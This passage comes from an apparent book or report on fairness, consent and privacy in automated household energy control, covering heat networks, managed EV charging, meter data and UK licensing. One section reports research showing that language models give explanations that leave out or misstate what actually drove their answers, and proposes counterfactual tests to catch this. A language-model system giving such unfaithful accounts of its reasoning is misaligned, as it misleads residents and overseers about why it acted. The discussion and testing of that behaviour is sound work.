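The researchers still decided what to change. In the first trial, some participants stayed on a wind-based tariff when it wasn't the cheapest because they thought it was better for the environment. Alan and colleagues removed the emphasis on renewable energy from the second version to concentrate on how people relate to automation. This made sense for the experiment, but it left out a preference that residents had spent their own reward money on. In *Towards Requirements for a Demand Side Response Energy Management System for Households* (2019), users listed decisions based on the availability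 of renewable energy among their reasons to stay involved with automation. One wanted the system to be "smart enough to kind of look after itself", and users were happy to hand over control within limits they had set, as long as an app kept them informed.

If the participants in the tariff trial had shared in the decisions, they might have kept the wind tariffs and added a setting for how much extra they would pay to use them. They would then have had a say in the software's goal as well as in how often it texted them.

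## Sharing energy limits across a city

When a resident overrides her thermostat, she mostly affects the people she lives with. On a shared heat network or a heavily loaded street cable, she also affects her neighbours. If the cable can carry 12 kW and one home uses 11 kW, the other homes must share the remaining 1 kW. A controller that serves many homes therefore has to decide whose heating or charging to limit, and the residents involved have often never met.

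### One controller for a town's heating

Rottne, a Swedish town of about 2,400 people, has a heat network with 180 connections. Two wood-fired boilers supply up to 2.5 megawatts (MW). Demand usually exceeds that when the outdoor temperature falls below about −1 °C, and a third boiler then burns a more expensive fuel made from rapeseed oil. The operator wants to use the third boiler as little as possible.

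Van Oevelen, Vanhoudt and colleagues (2020), in *Testing and performance evaluation of the STORM controller in two demonstration sites*, tested a self-learning controller that stores heat in the buildings themselves:

1. It forecasts the town's demand for heat and estimates how much heating the controlled buildings could move to another time.
2. It plans how to move heating out of the hours when demand would exceed 2.5 MW.
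3. It divides the plan among the buildings. A small program for each building works out how much that building can contribute within its own limits.
4. It raises the outdoor temperature reading that goes to the building's heating controls, which then take less heat, as they would in milder weather.
5. When the wood-fired boilers have capacity to spare, the building can take more heat again.

When the researchers instead made the false reading 8 °C colder for two hours, the controlled buildings' heat use rose from 582 to 1,141 kW.

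STORM controlled nine of the 180 connections, all serving large buildings, which together use 34% of the town's heat. The operator saves fuel, which may lower the price for every customer, but only the people in those buildings have their heating adjusted. Suppose demand is about to reach 2.7 MW, with the nine connections accounting for about 1 MW of it. To keep the third boiler off, the controller has to cut their heat by a fifth, while the villas' heating stays the same. At −14 °C, when the town needs 4.4 MW, even shutting off all nine would leave demand at 2.7 MW, so the third boiler would still run.

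Over the colder months between March 2018 and January 2019, the network needed 3.1% less heat from the third boiler than a model of earlier periods predicted. Without January, when peak heat rose for reasons the researchers could not explain, the reduction was 12.7%. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, gives only the higher figure, as 12.75%. An entry for the Global District Energy Climate Awards (2019) describes the final tests as covering four months of 2018, which also leaves out January.

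Both percentages are uncertain. The model predicted heat use from the time of day and the outdoor temperature alone. The researchers had usable data for only four of the controlled buildings. The rest of the network used 81.8 megawatt-hours (MWh) more than the model predicted, which is eleven times the 7.4 MWh reduction in peak heat.

The evaluation of peak heat also didn't use indoor temperatures, so it can't show whether anyone was colder. Van Oevelen and colleagues kept to very cautious comfort limits to avoid complaints, which makes serious discomfort unlikely but may have reduced the savings. There has been little research into how households experience such shifts in heating, according to *My apartment is cold!* (2021). In that study, tenants in 33 Swedish buildings kept diaries of how warm and how satisfied they felt while a central controller shifted the heating in eight of the buildings.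 Any network could add such a diary to its own trial.

In a second test, in Heerlen in the Netherlands, the building owners did not let the controller adjust their climate control, and the buildings' own heat pumps were also hard to control from outside. The team instead limited the flow of water at the stations that supply whole groups of buildings, a limit the owners could not refuse. This reduced peaks by 7.5% to 34%.

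Some uses of AI in heat networks don't require such a sacrifice. DTU's *Lower temperatures key to greener district heating* (2026) describes a Danish housing company that uses AI models to help find and correct faults in heating systems. Fixing a badly adjusted radiator circuit can help the tenant without taking heat from anyone else.

### Cars on a crowded neighbourhood grid

ElaadNL's *Variabele netcapaciteit Noord-Brabant/Limburg* describes managed charging at public stations in seven Dutch neighbourhoods. The local grid operator, Enexis, set a power limit for each neighbourhood that varied over the day. In De Schutskamp, in 's-Hertogenbosch, the lowest limit was 5 kW for each of eight charging stations, or 40 kW in total.

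Vattenfall, the company that runs the stations, divided this power equally among the cars that were charging. Four cars would get 10 kW each, and eight would get 5 kW each. If the equal share fell below 8 amperes, about 1.8 kW on a single-phase connection, the cars took turns, because such a low current could have sent all of them into a sleep mode. Each station sent its car a limit on how much it could draw.

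The limits cut the evening peak by 35% to 49%, while the average charging session delivered 2% to 4% less energy. The loss fell on drivers who parked briefly while the limit was tightest, such as someone visiting her mother from six to eight, because a car that stays overnight can make up the energy after the peak. If, for example, one session in ten was that short and only those sessions lost energy, an average loss of 3% would mean each lost about 30%.

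Ending a limit everywhere at once can create a new peak, as can happen after a utility event. This happened late in the evening in an earlier car-charging trial in Amsterdam. In *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018), researchers turned down 141 heat pumps for an hour and cut power use by an average of 159 kW, but it then rebounded to as much as 128 kW above normal. Enexis tried to avoid a new peak by raising the charging limit in steps.

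*Dutch EV charging trial shows peak congestion shift potential* (Latief, 2025) describes a later trial at almost 800 public stations in the same provinces. The companies found they could move at least half of the charging peak to later in the evening and night. Drivers could opt out through an app.

Fixed daily limits can slow charging on evenings when the grid has room. TenderNed's *Huidige status congestie met betrekking tot netbewust laden*, an annex to a public tender, covers 118 neighbourhood transformers where Enexis managed charging in the winter of 2025–26. Only 24 were overloaded, for an average of seven hours each, and 39 never went above 80% of capacity. The limits may have prevented more overloads, so these figures don't prove that they were unnecessary. From the winter of 2026–27, Enexis expects to announce limits a day ahead, when its forecasts show a need.

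In Liander's *Pilot netbewust thuisladen* (2025), 330 customers had their home charging reduced or moved on weekday evenings. Evening load fell by up to 68% among those on fixed tariffs. The three companies passed on the grid operators' entire payment to participants, but in the trial at public stations, the companies were still studying how to reward drivers.

This difference matters because many people have no driveway. In Nederland Elektrisch's *Nationaal Laadonderzoek 2025* (2025), 30% of electric-car drivers said that switching public chargers off in the evening would be very annoying or a problem, down from 43% a year earlier. But 67% of respondents could park on their own land, compared with 27% of Dutch households, so the survey under-represents people who depend on public chargers.

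### City buildings, street lights and unproven claims

A city can reduce its own demand before it asks residents to reduce theirs. A library that closes at six can turn down the heating afterwards without making anyone uncomfortable. Dimming street lights offers less, and people walking home cannot opt out of it. Dimming a thousand 50-watt lamps by 30% would free 15 kW, enough to charge about four cars slowly.

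Cities and suppliers also announce benefits they have not measured. City of Lahti (2024), in Finland, lists a calculated annual saving of 67.4 MWh from intelligent heating control in a building of 94 flats. Danfoss, which supplies Leanheat heating software, suggests that the Finnish city of Järvenpää could demolish its peak-load plant once enough buildings join. In an entry for the Global District Energy Climate Awards, the energy company Fortum wrote that consumers "wouldn't notice" short interruptions to their heating, but only the consumers can confirm this.

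Even measured results need checking. Hot Cool's *Digitalisation of the Danish District Heating Sector* reports that Leanheat cut peak heat by 22% per building in a Danish demonstration. The figure compares the single highest peak in each of two years and leaves out "obvious outliers", so one unusual morning could change it a lot. The CORDIS summary of STORM claims that Heerlen's network could connect another 48,200 "home equivalents" after its capacity rose by about 42%. The network served 177,291 square metres of floor space, roughly 1,800 homes of 100 square metres each. A 42% increase would therefore add hundreds of homes, not tens of thousands, unless a "home equivalent" is quite different from a home.

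### Three homes and 12 kilowatts

Suppose three homes ask for 11, 7 and 2 kW, and only 12 kW is available. Proportional sharing gives each home 60% of its request. Another rule serves the smallest requests first and splits the rest equally, so the third home gets its full 2 kW and the others get 5 kW each.

Under proportional sharing, a home can get more power by overstating its request. If the first home asks for 22 kW instead of 11, its share rises from 6.6 to 8.5 kW, while the others fall to 2.7 and 0.8 kW. Its neighbours then have a reason to exaggerate too, and soon the controller can't learn from the requests how much power each home needs. Under the smallest-first rule, the first home gets 5 kW whether it asks for 11 or 22. The third home gains nothing by exaggerating either, because it already gets all it can use.

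The smallest-first rule has a different weakness, because a household can get more power by registering more chargers. If the first home registers two chargers and requests 5.5 kW for each, each charger gets 3.3 kW. That household's total rises from 5 to 6.7 kW, and the second home's drops to 3.3 kW. An operator can prevent this by counting households instead of chargers. The equal split in the Dutch trial counted charging cars, so two cars from the same household could get two shares.

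Neither rule takes account of why people want the power. The table adds three that do, with invented circumstances for each.

| Rule | First home asks for 11 kW | Second home asks for 7 kW | Third home asks for 2 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Smallest first, then equal | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| By need: the second home must have 6 kW to keep a frail resident warm, and the others share the rest | 4 | 6 | 2 |
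| By departure: the first home's car leaves tonight, the second's at six in the morning, the third's at eight | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| By payment: the second home offers most per kWh, then the first | 5 | 7 | 0 |

The third home's car can charge once the first has left, so the departure rule is less harsh on that home than it looks. The rule would help the short-stay drivers who lost out in the Dutch trial. Some drivers would claim to leave earlier than they do, so the operator would have to compare their stated departure times with when they unplug.

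Priority by need protects the people a cut would harm most, but someone has to decide which needs count, and people may have to disclose an illness. The later trial at 800 stations let drivers decide for themselves. AutoRAI's *Waarom een Nederlands experiment met laadpalen die nauwelijks stroom leveren* gives the example of a doctor on night duty, who could bypass the limit and charge at full speed.

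Such a bypass works only if few people use it at once. In another Dutch trial described by ElaadNL, drivers overrode the limit in 3% of sessions, and most of those drivers tried it only once. If a third of drivers overrode the limit on the same cold evening, the transformer could overload, or the remaining cars would get almost no power.

Making residents pay to override an energy limit discourages casual use without requiring anyone to prove a need. ElaadNL's *Een stabiel elektriciteitsnet door slim laden aan huis* (2022) describes a trial in which home chargers had a button that temporarily lifted the limit. Participants started with a reward of up to €50. They could press the button twice a month for free, and each further press reduced the reward by €1. But a euro matters more to a poor household, so willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as urgency. The two free presses reduce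 this problem because everyone gets the same number.

It would probably work best for the operator to guarantee each home a minimum amount of power and share the rest among cars by departure time, with a few free overrides for emergencies. Zweistra's *Flexibel opladen* describes such a minimum, a basic capacity that is always available to every connection. Nobody then has to prove they need the first few hundred watts or few kilowatts.

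### Who loses power in an emergency

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas disabled power plants and gas equipment while people were turning up their heating. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, ordered local utilities to cut demand, by about 20 GW at the worst point.

Utilities usually rotate these power cuts among circuits, each feeding a group of streets, and try to spare circuits that serve hospitals and other critical sites. In Texas the shortage was so large that some utilities had too few other circuits to rotate. Many homes lost power for days, while homes that happened to share a circuit with a hospital kept it. Utilities also cut power to gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants.

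Households near a hospital kept their electricity because of where the switches were, not because anyone had decided they should. If meters or home controllers could hold each household to a low limit, a utility could share the shortage more evenly. For example, 1,000 homes on a circuit that each want 3 kW need 3 MW in total. With only 1 MW available, the utility could limit every home to 1 kW, enough for a refrigerator, lights and some medical equipment. That much power would not heat an all-electric house in a storm, and the system would fail if the communication links went down. The utility would still need a plan for people who depend on heating or on larger medical machines.

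### Who chose the rule

In the Dutch trial, Enexis decided how much power each neighbourhood could have, and Vattenfall could divide it as it chose. ElaadNL describes sharing power only among active cars as the simplest method. Simplicity is a sensible engineering reason to use this method, but the method also determines which residents leave with less charge.

Councils could have set the rule in the contract. TenderNed describes how a growing number of municipalities in North Brabant and Limburg buy public charging together, with large tenders in 2020 and 2024 and technical requirements for the stations. A council could require a guaranteed minimum, priority for short stays, and published results that separate short stays from overnight ones. It needs to do this before signing, because changing the terms later may be expensive. Few residents read tender documents, so a council that wants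 their views must ask for them early. Netbeheer Nederland's *Netbewust Laden* describes data that grid operators can give municipalities on where they expect shortages. A council could use this data to decide which neighbourhoods to consult first.

A sharing rule also covers only people who are already connected. According to *De impact van satellietlaadpalen* (van Sambeek, van der Schaaf-Punt and Usmani, 2026), new priority rules from the Dutch regulator threatened to stop new connections for public chargers in areas with grid congestion from 1 July 2026. Residents of a street without a charger would then have no share.

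*Can Automated Smart-Homes increase Energy Efficiency and Grid Flexibility?* (Stumpf, 2021) examines three kinds of justice in automated homes in Stavanger, Norway. Distributive justice concerns who gets what, procedural justice concerns who decides, and recognition concerns whose needs the decision-makers notice. An equal split of charging power can look fair in distributive terms even if nobody consulted residents or considered nurses who leave for a night shift at nine.

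Elections give residents some influence, particularly where the city owns the utility, but hardly anyone will choose a mayor for her views on car charging. A referendum suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether the city should manage public charging, better than a choice among the five rules in the table. For that choice, a council could convene a citizens' panel, whose members are chosen by lot and hear from engineers and affected households before recommending a rule. The panel should include renters, people who drive at night and people who depend on electric heating. If the council rejects a recommendation, it should explain why in public.

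Residents can object to a rule only if they know about it. Some cities, including Amsterdam and Helsinki, keep public registers of the algorithms they use. A useful entry for a charging controller would state who gets priority, who chose that order, which drivers have had their charging cut the most and where to complain. A city's register may not cover software that a grid operator or charging company runs, so the council would need to make a register entry a condition of the contract.

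### How Illinois communities choose a supplier together

Illinois has tried collective choice on a large scale, though for electricity supply and not for control of devices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Aggregation of electrical load by municipalities, townships, and counties* lets a local government negotiate a supply contract for its residents and small businesses. To enrol everyone who doesn't opt out, the government must first hold a referendum and win a majority of the votes cast. If the referendum fails, the government can enrol only people who opt in.

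The local government must also hold at least two public hearings on its plan. The plan must treat residential customers equitably and describe any services to manage demand. The government must tell residents about the charges and their right to opt out. Plug In Illinois' *Municipal Aggregation* explains that residents opt out by returning a notice, and that suppliers may not charge residents a fee for leaving later.

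Deryugina, MacKay and Reif, in *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand*, found that 741 of about 2,100 communities in the two main utility areas had voted for aggregation by March 2016. In the larger area, 300 communities in their sample approved it and 36 rejected it. Newspapers reported that 3% to 10% of customers opted out. The low rate partly reflects inertia, as in the Sacramento trial of default price plans.

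Residents had been free to choose their own supplier since 2002, but by 2009 only 234 residential customers had switched. One Illinois village argued, in a plan published by American Legal Publishing, that households often lack the resources to compare suppliers and negotiate good terms alone.

By the end of the first year after a referendum approving aggregation, electricity prices were 24% lower than in similar communities that had not approved it. Much of the saving came from timing, because the main utility was locked into an expensive long-term contract when the price of gas fell. *CUB's Guide to Municipal Electricity Aggregation*, from the Citizens Utility Board, warns that savings are not guaranteed. Households also used 6.1% more electricity, and nearly all the communities picked the cheapest supplier. A city that hopes to cut emissions through aggregation would have to make lower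 emissions an explicit condition of the contract.

The argument about consent continued after majority approval. City of Belleville's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites the November 2012 referendum in answer to the question of how a community can enrol residents without their approval. A resident who voted no or moved to the city later may not find that convincing. Illinois General Assembly's *HB5900* (2024), a bill introduced by Representative John Cabello, proposed to remove the opt-out form of aggregation.

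### Majority decisions and the right to refuse

The argument for deciding together is stronger for a shared cable than for a supply contract, because neighbours can keep their supplier when an Illinois household leaves its community's scheme, but they have less power when a cable is at capacity and one household refuses any limit. Separate negotiations would also favour people with the time and money to hold out for better terms, and one refusal could block an arrangement that helps everybody else.

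But a majority can easily vote for a saving that burdens a minority. Most homes in Rottne would have no reason to oppose a plan that adjusts the heating at nine other connections. In Illinois, households on a special rate for electric heating might not save under aggregation, but only about one household in ten heats with electricity, so they would be outvoted. Low turnout also weakens the majority's claim. If 40% of electors vote and 55% of them say yes, only 22% of the electorate has approved the plan.

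Residents can reasonably vote on how to share a cable's capacity and which driver charges first, but they should not vote on how cold someone else's bedroom may get. Each household should keep the right to set its own minimum temperature and to refuse remote control of its devices, even when the rest of the street has agreed to it.

A household that refuses control must still stay within the cable's limit, but it could take a fixed share of the power instead. In the three-home example, each home's fixed share would be 4 kW. If the third home refused to take part, it would keep its 4 kW but use only 2. The other two would then have 8 kW to divide instead of 10, so each would lose 1 kW. The neighbours could offer to pay the third home for its unused 2 kW, and it would be free to decline.

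## What residents can see: records, explanations and household data

A household that takes a fixed 4 kW share of a street's power needs a record of what the controller did to check that it got 4 kW. A resident who agreed to a 1 °C change and woke up cold needs the same kind of record to check whether the temperature changed by more than that. But a detailed record also reveals how people live at home, and others may want to see it.

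### A record of one action

With a good record, residents can find answers to their questions without making a phone call. This entry describes a hypothetical evening when an aggregator turned down the heating.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Living-room set-point went from 20 °C to 19 °C, 5–7 p.m.; lowest reading 19.1 °C |
| Who gave the instruction? | The aggregator, through the thermostat's maker, under the permission you gave on 3 October |
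| Why? | To lower the regional evening peak; no emergency |
| What did it save? | About 2 kWh moved to after 7 p.m., worth 50p on your bill (estimate) |
| Who received money? | The aggregator, £1.20; you, 40p |
| How can you prevent a repeat? | Set your minimum to 20 °C, or switch off heating events |

The second and third lines are the hardest to fill in, because the command may pass through several companies. If a utility sends the thermostat's maker only a new set-point, the maker's app can't show who wanted the change or why. Each company has to pass that information on with the command. One Colorado customer would have avoided a $99 service call if her thermostat had displayed the programme's name.

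The energy saving is an estimate, so the record should name the baseline used and subtract any extra energy the home used to warm up again. Some aggregators earn a fee for having capacity available all season, so no payment is tied to a particular evening. In that case, the record could give the season's total and the household's share. Someone who gets 40p for a cooler evening has good reason to ask whether the company got £1.20 or £12, although companies may object that this exposes their commercial terms.

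A record for residents is more useful if it lists only the actions that affected comfort, readiness or cost, along with every attempted override, successful or not. A controller that replans every five minutes makes 288 plans a day, and most of them change nothing a resident would notice.

Existing apps cover part of this. As usually described, Ecobee's downloadable history lists the set-points, room temperature and equipment running time for every five-minute interval, which would help an engineer reconstruct the evening in the table. Google's simpler history for Nest thermostats shows hours of heating or cooling each day and marks a likely reason for unusual use, such as the weather or a manual change, which would help a resident understand a high bill. Neither is designed to show who asked for an action and who earned money from it.

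### Explanations that match the calculation

A record can also explain why the controller chose one action over another. If the controller minimises cost plus discomfort, the explanation can come straight from the calculation: "Lowering the heating saved 50p. At your comfort weight of 10p, the discomfort counted as 20p." The program can also rerun the plan with other weights and report that any weight above 25p would have kept the room at 20 °C, so the resident knows which setting to change.

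A language model can write an explanation that is just as convincing without using the calculation. For example, it might find a dinner in the calendar and write that the heating went down "because you were out". That explanation would be wrong if the controller never looked at the calendar.

Changing an input shows the difference. Someone can delete the dinner, leave everything else alone, and run both the controller and the explanation again.

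| | Explanation changes | Explanation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Action changes | The explanation may be faithful, if it changed in the right way | The explanation leaves out something that affected the action |
| Action stays the same | The explanation gave a reason that made no difference by itself | The input probably didn't matter, so the explanation shouldn't cite it |

If the heating still goes down without the dinner, but the explanation changes to "because you prefer cool evenings", the model is generating reasons to fit the result.

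Removing one reason and rerunning the controller once doesn't always show whether that reason mattered. A controller might run the washing machine at 1 p.m. both because electricity is cheap then and because the baby is awake. If the tester removes only one of these reasons, the wash stays at 1 p.m., so the tester has to remove both together. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so each version of the test needs repeated runs. Residents can't rerun last night's heating decision themselves, so the maker would have to keep the inputs and offer a "what if" button, or let an independent tester use a copy of the system.

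Researchers have used this kind of test to show that language models can leave out what influenced their answers when they explain them. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often and justified it with reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Nudges of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in newer models that reason step by step.

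An explanation can misstate why a program acted even when no language model wrote it. In the Indiana house, an app that quoted the reinforcement-learning program's stated comfort weight would have reported the setting correctly but given the wrong reason for the cold rooms, because a separate internal weight guided the training. An explanation can also describe the goal accurately when the action fails to meet it. For example, two language-model agents stated the car's deadline correctly but scheduled charging to finish after it. The safest use of a language model here is to put the program's own figures into readable sentences, with a separate check that the figures still match the record.

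Explanations can help people understand a system or only make them trust it, seemingly depending on the explanation and the task. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system at work and then tested their understanding. People who were told why the system had acted understood it better and trusted it more. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people answer questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and didn't improve the joint results.

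Neither experiment concerned home energy, but a utility could easily combine them. It could show residents a week of the controller's actions with explanations, then ask what the controller would do on an evening when the price is twice as high. Correct predictions would show that residents understand how it behaves. The same week could include a few badly suited plans to test for persuasion, as suggested earlier. Satisfaction scores can't replace these tests, especially since personal wording alone can raise acceptance of an unchanged plan.

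### What a meter reading reveals

A company needs data to produce these records, and some of it describes the residents more than the equipment. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*, a federal appeals court case about smart meters, Judge Kanne (2018) explains how electricity use can reveal what happens in a home. Appliances such as refrigerators, televisions, respirators and lamps for growing plants draw power in different patterns, known as load signatures. Software compares a home's readings with a library of these patterns to estimate which appliances are there and when people use them.

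How well this works depends on how often the meter takes a reading. Suppose a 3 kW kettle boils for three minutes, using 0.15 kWh. The table shows how much the kettle adds to a reading that covers the whole boil, and what someone could plausibly learn from readings of that length.

| Length of reading | Kettle adds | What the readings could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 3 kW, for three minutes | Probably a kettle, and the minute when someone switched it on |
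| 15 minutes | 0.6 kW | Someone is probably up; car charging stands out |
| One hour | 0.15 kW | A rough daily routine |
| One day | 0.006 kW | Whether the household is away |
| One month | Almost nothing | Unusually high total use |

Automation makes some of these inferences less reliable. A heat pump that starts at six doesn't prove that anyone is awake. Meter data can show when a driver got home if the car charges on arrival, but not if a controller delays charging until midnight. The company running the controller may still know, with little need for inference, when the driver plugged in, when she plans to leave and whether the thermostat's sensor detects anyone in the hall. Limits on meter data alone would therefore leave much of the information about an automated home exposed.

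### Keeping less data

In *Privacy-Preserving in Smart Home Environments*, Maathuis (2024) recommends processing data in or near the home, encrypting it, and applying differential privacy, which hides individuals in published statistics. Each measure withholds different information, and how much this hinders the controller depends on its task.

With **local processing**, the home downloads prices and weather forecasts, works out its own schedule and sends out only what others need, such as "can use 1 kW less from five to seven". A single home loses little control quality this way, because a solver can plan its day in under a second. The company doesn't get the detailed readings that would help it find faults or learn from many homes, and it still needs some measurement before it pays for a reduction. If all the homes on a street independently pick the same cheap half-hour, they create a new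 peak in demand, so the grid operator has to send limits back. The offers can also reveal what is happening in a home, since one that suddenly offers 7 kW probably has a car plugged in.

A language-model agent can undo much of this protection. If the model runs on a company's server, anything residents tell it, such as when the baby sleeps, goes to that server even if their meter readings stay in the house.

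**Aggregation.** An operator monitoring a cable needs the total load, and one kettle is hard to detect in a total for 50 homes. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add up encrypted readings without decrypting them, so the operator could get the total without anyone seeing the individual numbers. The total stays exact, but calculating it takes more computation. Someone with a total for 50 homes and another for 49 of them could still subtract to find the last home's reading.

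Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each total. Its strength is a number, ε. Including or leaving out any one home can change the probability of a published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. With a common type of noise, called Laplace noise:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × the most one home can add ÷ ε

If one home can add at most 10 kW and ε is 1, the noise is about 14 kW. That is 0.7% of the total for 1,000 homes using 2 kW each, which hardly matters. For three homes using 12 kW in total, the noise is larger than the total itself, and a controller that relied on the noisy figure could overload the cable.

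Publishing more totals weakens the protection. To keep ε at 1 for a whole day of half-hourly totals, the operator has to use an ε of 1/48 for each one. The noise in each total then grows to about 680 kW, which is a third of the total for 1,000 homes but only 0.3% of the total for 100,000. Adding noise therefore works much better for regional forecasts than for street-level control, where strict limits on who may see the readings matter more.

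Deleting meter readings sooner would limit how much of a household's history an intruder or investigator could study. Naperville, the Illinois city in the case, kept readings for up to three years. At one every 15 minutes, that is about 105,000 readings per home. Deleting them after 30 days would leave 2,880, which would still show the household's recent electricity use but nothing older.

Some uses need little history. The baseline in the Canadian trial came from five earlier weekdays. A controller can also keep its estimate of how fast the house loses heat after deleting the readings used to calculate it. Without those readings, it loses detail about last January, so its first forecasts next winter may be worse. A billing dispute may also require older totals. The company could keep daily totals for those purposes and delete the rest, while the resident could store her record of automatic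 actions at home for as long as she likes.

### Naperville: a reasonable search

The city of Naperville owns its electric utility. With an $11 million federal grant, it began replacing old meters with ones that take a reading every 15 minutes. Residents couldn't opt out, but they could request a meter without wireless transmission. That meter recorded equally detailed data, which someone had to collect by hand.

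A residents' group sued, alleging that the 15-minute readings revealed when people slept, ate and left home. It mainly claimed that collecting them violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. The district court dismissed two complaints and refused to allow a third because it thought that one would fail too. The appeals court therefore had to assume that the group's allegations were true, without a trial on what the readings actually reveal.

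Kanne concluded that collecting the readings was a search. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court treated thermal imaging of a house as a search, although the images showed only that parts of the building were hot. The readings were at least as revealing. The city argued that residents had voluntarily shared their data by buying electricity, but the court replied that people who want power at home have no real choice about sharing that data.

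The city still won, because the court found the search reasonable. The utility's employees, not the police, collected the data, and they did not intend to prosecute anyone. City policy required a warrant or court order before the utility gave data to others. The court weighed this limited intrusion against quicker repairs after power cuts, prices that vary with the time of day, and lower costs.

The ruling is narrow, and Kanne warned that the answer could change if the city took readings more often or if police could get them more easily. The finding in residents' favour, that collecting the readings is a search, may not last either. Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis, reads that finding as applying at least until smart meters come into general public use, and many more homes have them now. But the opinion's test is whether the public routinely uses the technology, and few people use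 smart meters to study their neighbours' homes, so a later court could decide either way.

### Sacramento: data for the police

SMUD, the Sacramento utility that ran the trial of default price plans, gave customer data to police for years. Police asked for customers in a zip code who used more than a threshold amount of electricity, because growing cannabis indoors takes a lot of power. Such searches could use monthly totals, which the utility needs for billing anyway, so neither reading meters less often than every 15 minutes nor keeping the controller in the home would have prevented them.

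High electricity use is also weak evidence of a crime. Alfonso Nguyen, a plaintiff, gives his account in *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, a case page from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that represented him. He says sheriff's deputies came to his home twice. The first time, one pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house without a warrant. The second time, deputies told him that SMUD had reported high electricity use, and they accused him of growing marijuana, which he says no one in his home had ever done.

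The suit began in September 2022. EFF alleges that the city imposed nearly $100 million in fines over two years, more than 85% of it on owners of Asian descent, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list. These claims come from one side of the case, and the court did not base its final orders on them.

In January 2026, Sacramento County Superior Court ruled against SMUD on its duty to keep customer data confidential under California's Public Utilities Code (*Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate*, 2026). It mattered that police had repeatedly requested data for whole zip codes, using a form SMUD had drafted with a claim of an "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. The court ordered SMUD to stop giving police zip-code data on the basis of an ongoing investigation when none existed.

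The plaintiffs won only in part. The court rejected their claim under the state constitution and all their claims against the city and its police chief, and it found that the advocacy group among them had no standing to sue. The order also doesn't bar requests tied to a real investigation. The case doesn't test the warning in Naperville about easier police access, because SMUD lost under a state confidentiality law.

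The two sides then argued about costs. In March, EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) sought about $2.09 million in fees. SMUD's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the suit was over-litigated and that SMUD's opponents had only partly succeeded. The latest steps appear to be a fee ruling that became final on 22 May 2026 and a final return of the writ, normally a report on compliance, on 28 May, though EFF lists both documents without naming the case.

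According to the EFF motion, SMUD searched the data of all 650,000 customers each time it answered a request, but kept few of its communications with police. The lawyers had to piece together what happened from nearly 100,000 pages, some from other local governments. Nguyen did not learn that SMUD had passed on his data until deputies were at his door. A household's record should therefore list disclosures as well as automatic actions. For each disclosure, it should show who asked for the data, what they received and under what authority. If a court orders secrecy during an investigation, the entry can appear when the order ends.

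## What the law requires of those who control household energy use

SMUD lost its case in Sacramento because a California statute limits what a utility may do with customers' data. Much less law governs what a company may do with customers' heating. Great Britain is now writing a licence for companies that control household devices. Several European Union laws bear on the subject, but no single law covers it. In the United States, most of the rules come from state regulators and contracts.

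### Who will need a British licence

Under the plan DESNZ confirmed in August 2026, companies can apply for a load control licence from March 2027. From March 2028, it will be an offence to control certain household devices without a licence or an exemption.

Two kinds of business need a licence. A Load Controller creates the signal that controls a device, or alters a signal to change what the device does. A Flexibility Service Provider contracts with the household. A resident who programs her own charger is neither, and according to Mondaq the definition excludes the person who uses the appliance.

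DESNZ sorts the messages that reach a device into three types:

- An instruction gives the device a schedule, such as "start charging at one in the morning".
- A constraint sets a boundary, such as "stay below 5 kW from five to seven".
- An incentive, such as a list of prices, leaves the device to work out its own schedule.

Only instructions and constraints now count as load control, so a supplier that only publishes half-hourly prices needs no load control licence, even if car chargers respond to them. Under an earlier version of the plan, according to CMS's *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*, a supplier would have been controlling load if its price signal led a home energy manager to pause a car's charging.

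The licence applies to devices that DESNZ listed in a separate notice. The list includes private charge points, the batteries of private cars, home batteries, and electric heating such as storage heaters, hot-water cylinders and heat pumps that supply radiators. Devices that control any of these are also covered, so a thermostat is covered if it controls a heat pump of this kind, but not if it controls only a gas boiler.

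Washing machines, public charge points and ordinary air conditioners are not on the list, so an air-conditioning lockout like Xcel's in Colorado would need no licence in Britain.

### When the rules take effect

The timetable has slipped. In DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)* (2025), the ministry planned to put the regulations before Parliament and open applications by the end of 2026. It now intends to publish the final licence conditions first, then put the regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026. Both Houses must approve DESNZ's draft *Electricity Act 1989 (Load Control Licence) Regulations 2026*. Neither DESNZ's page on the licence nor Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* shows any change since 7 August 2026.

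### What a licensed company owes its customers

The Flexibility Service Provider owes the duties to customers because it holds the contract. It must treat customers fairly, which includes giving clear information and taking extra care with people in vulnerable situations. It must also join the Energy Ombudsman scheme, so a customer can take a complaint further without going to court.

The company may recommend only services that suit the customer's needs. This could matter most for heating. If a company offered separate programmes for heating and hot water, and pressed the heating programme on a couple with a newborn, it would struggle to show that this was the suitable one. But two respondents to the consultation pointed out that a company can judge suitability only from what customers tell it.

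Before a customer signs, the company has to explain the charges, the length of the contract, how to leave and what rewards it offers, if any. It must also explain what happens if she registers the same device with another provider. A company can still insist on being the only one to control her car, as long as it says so clearly in advance.

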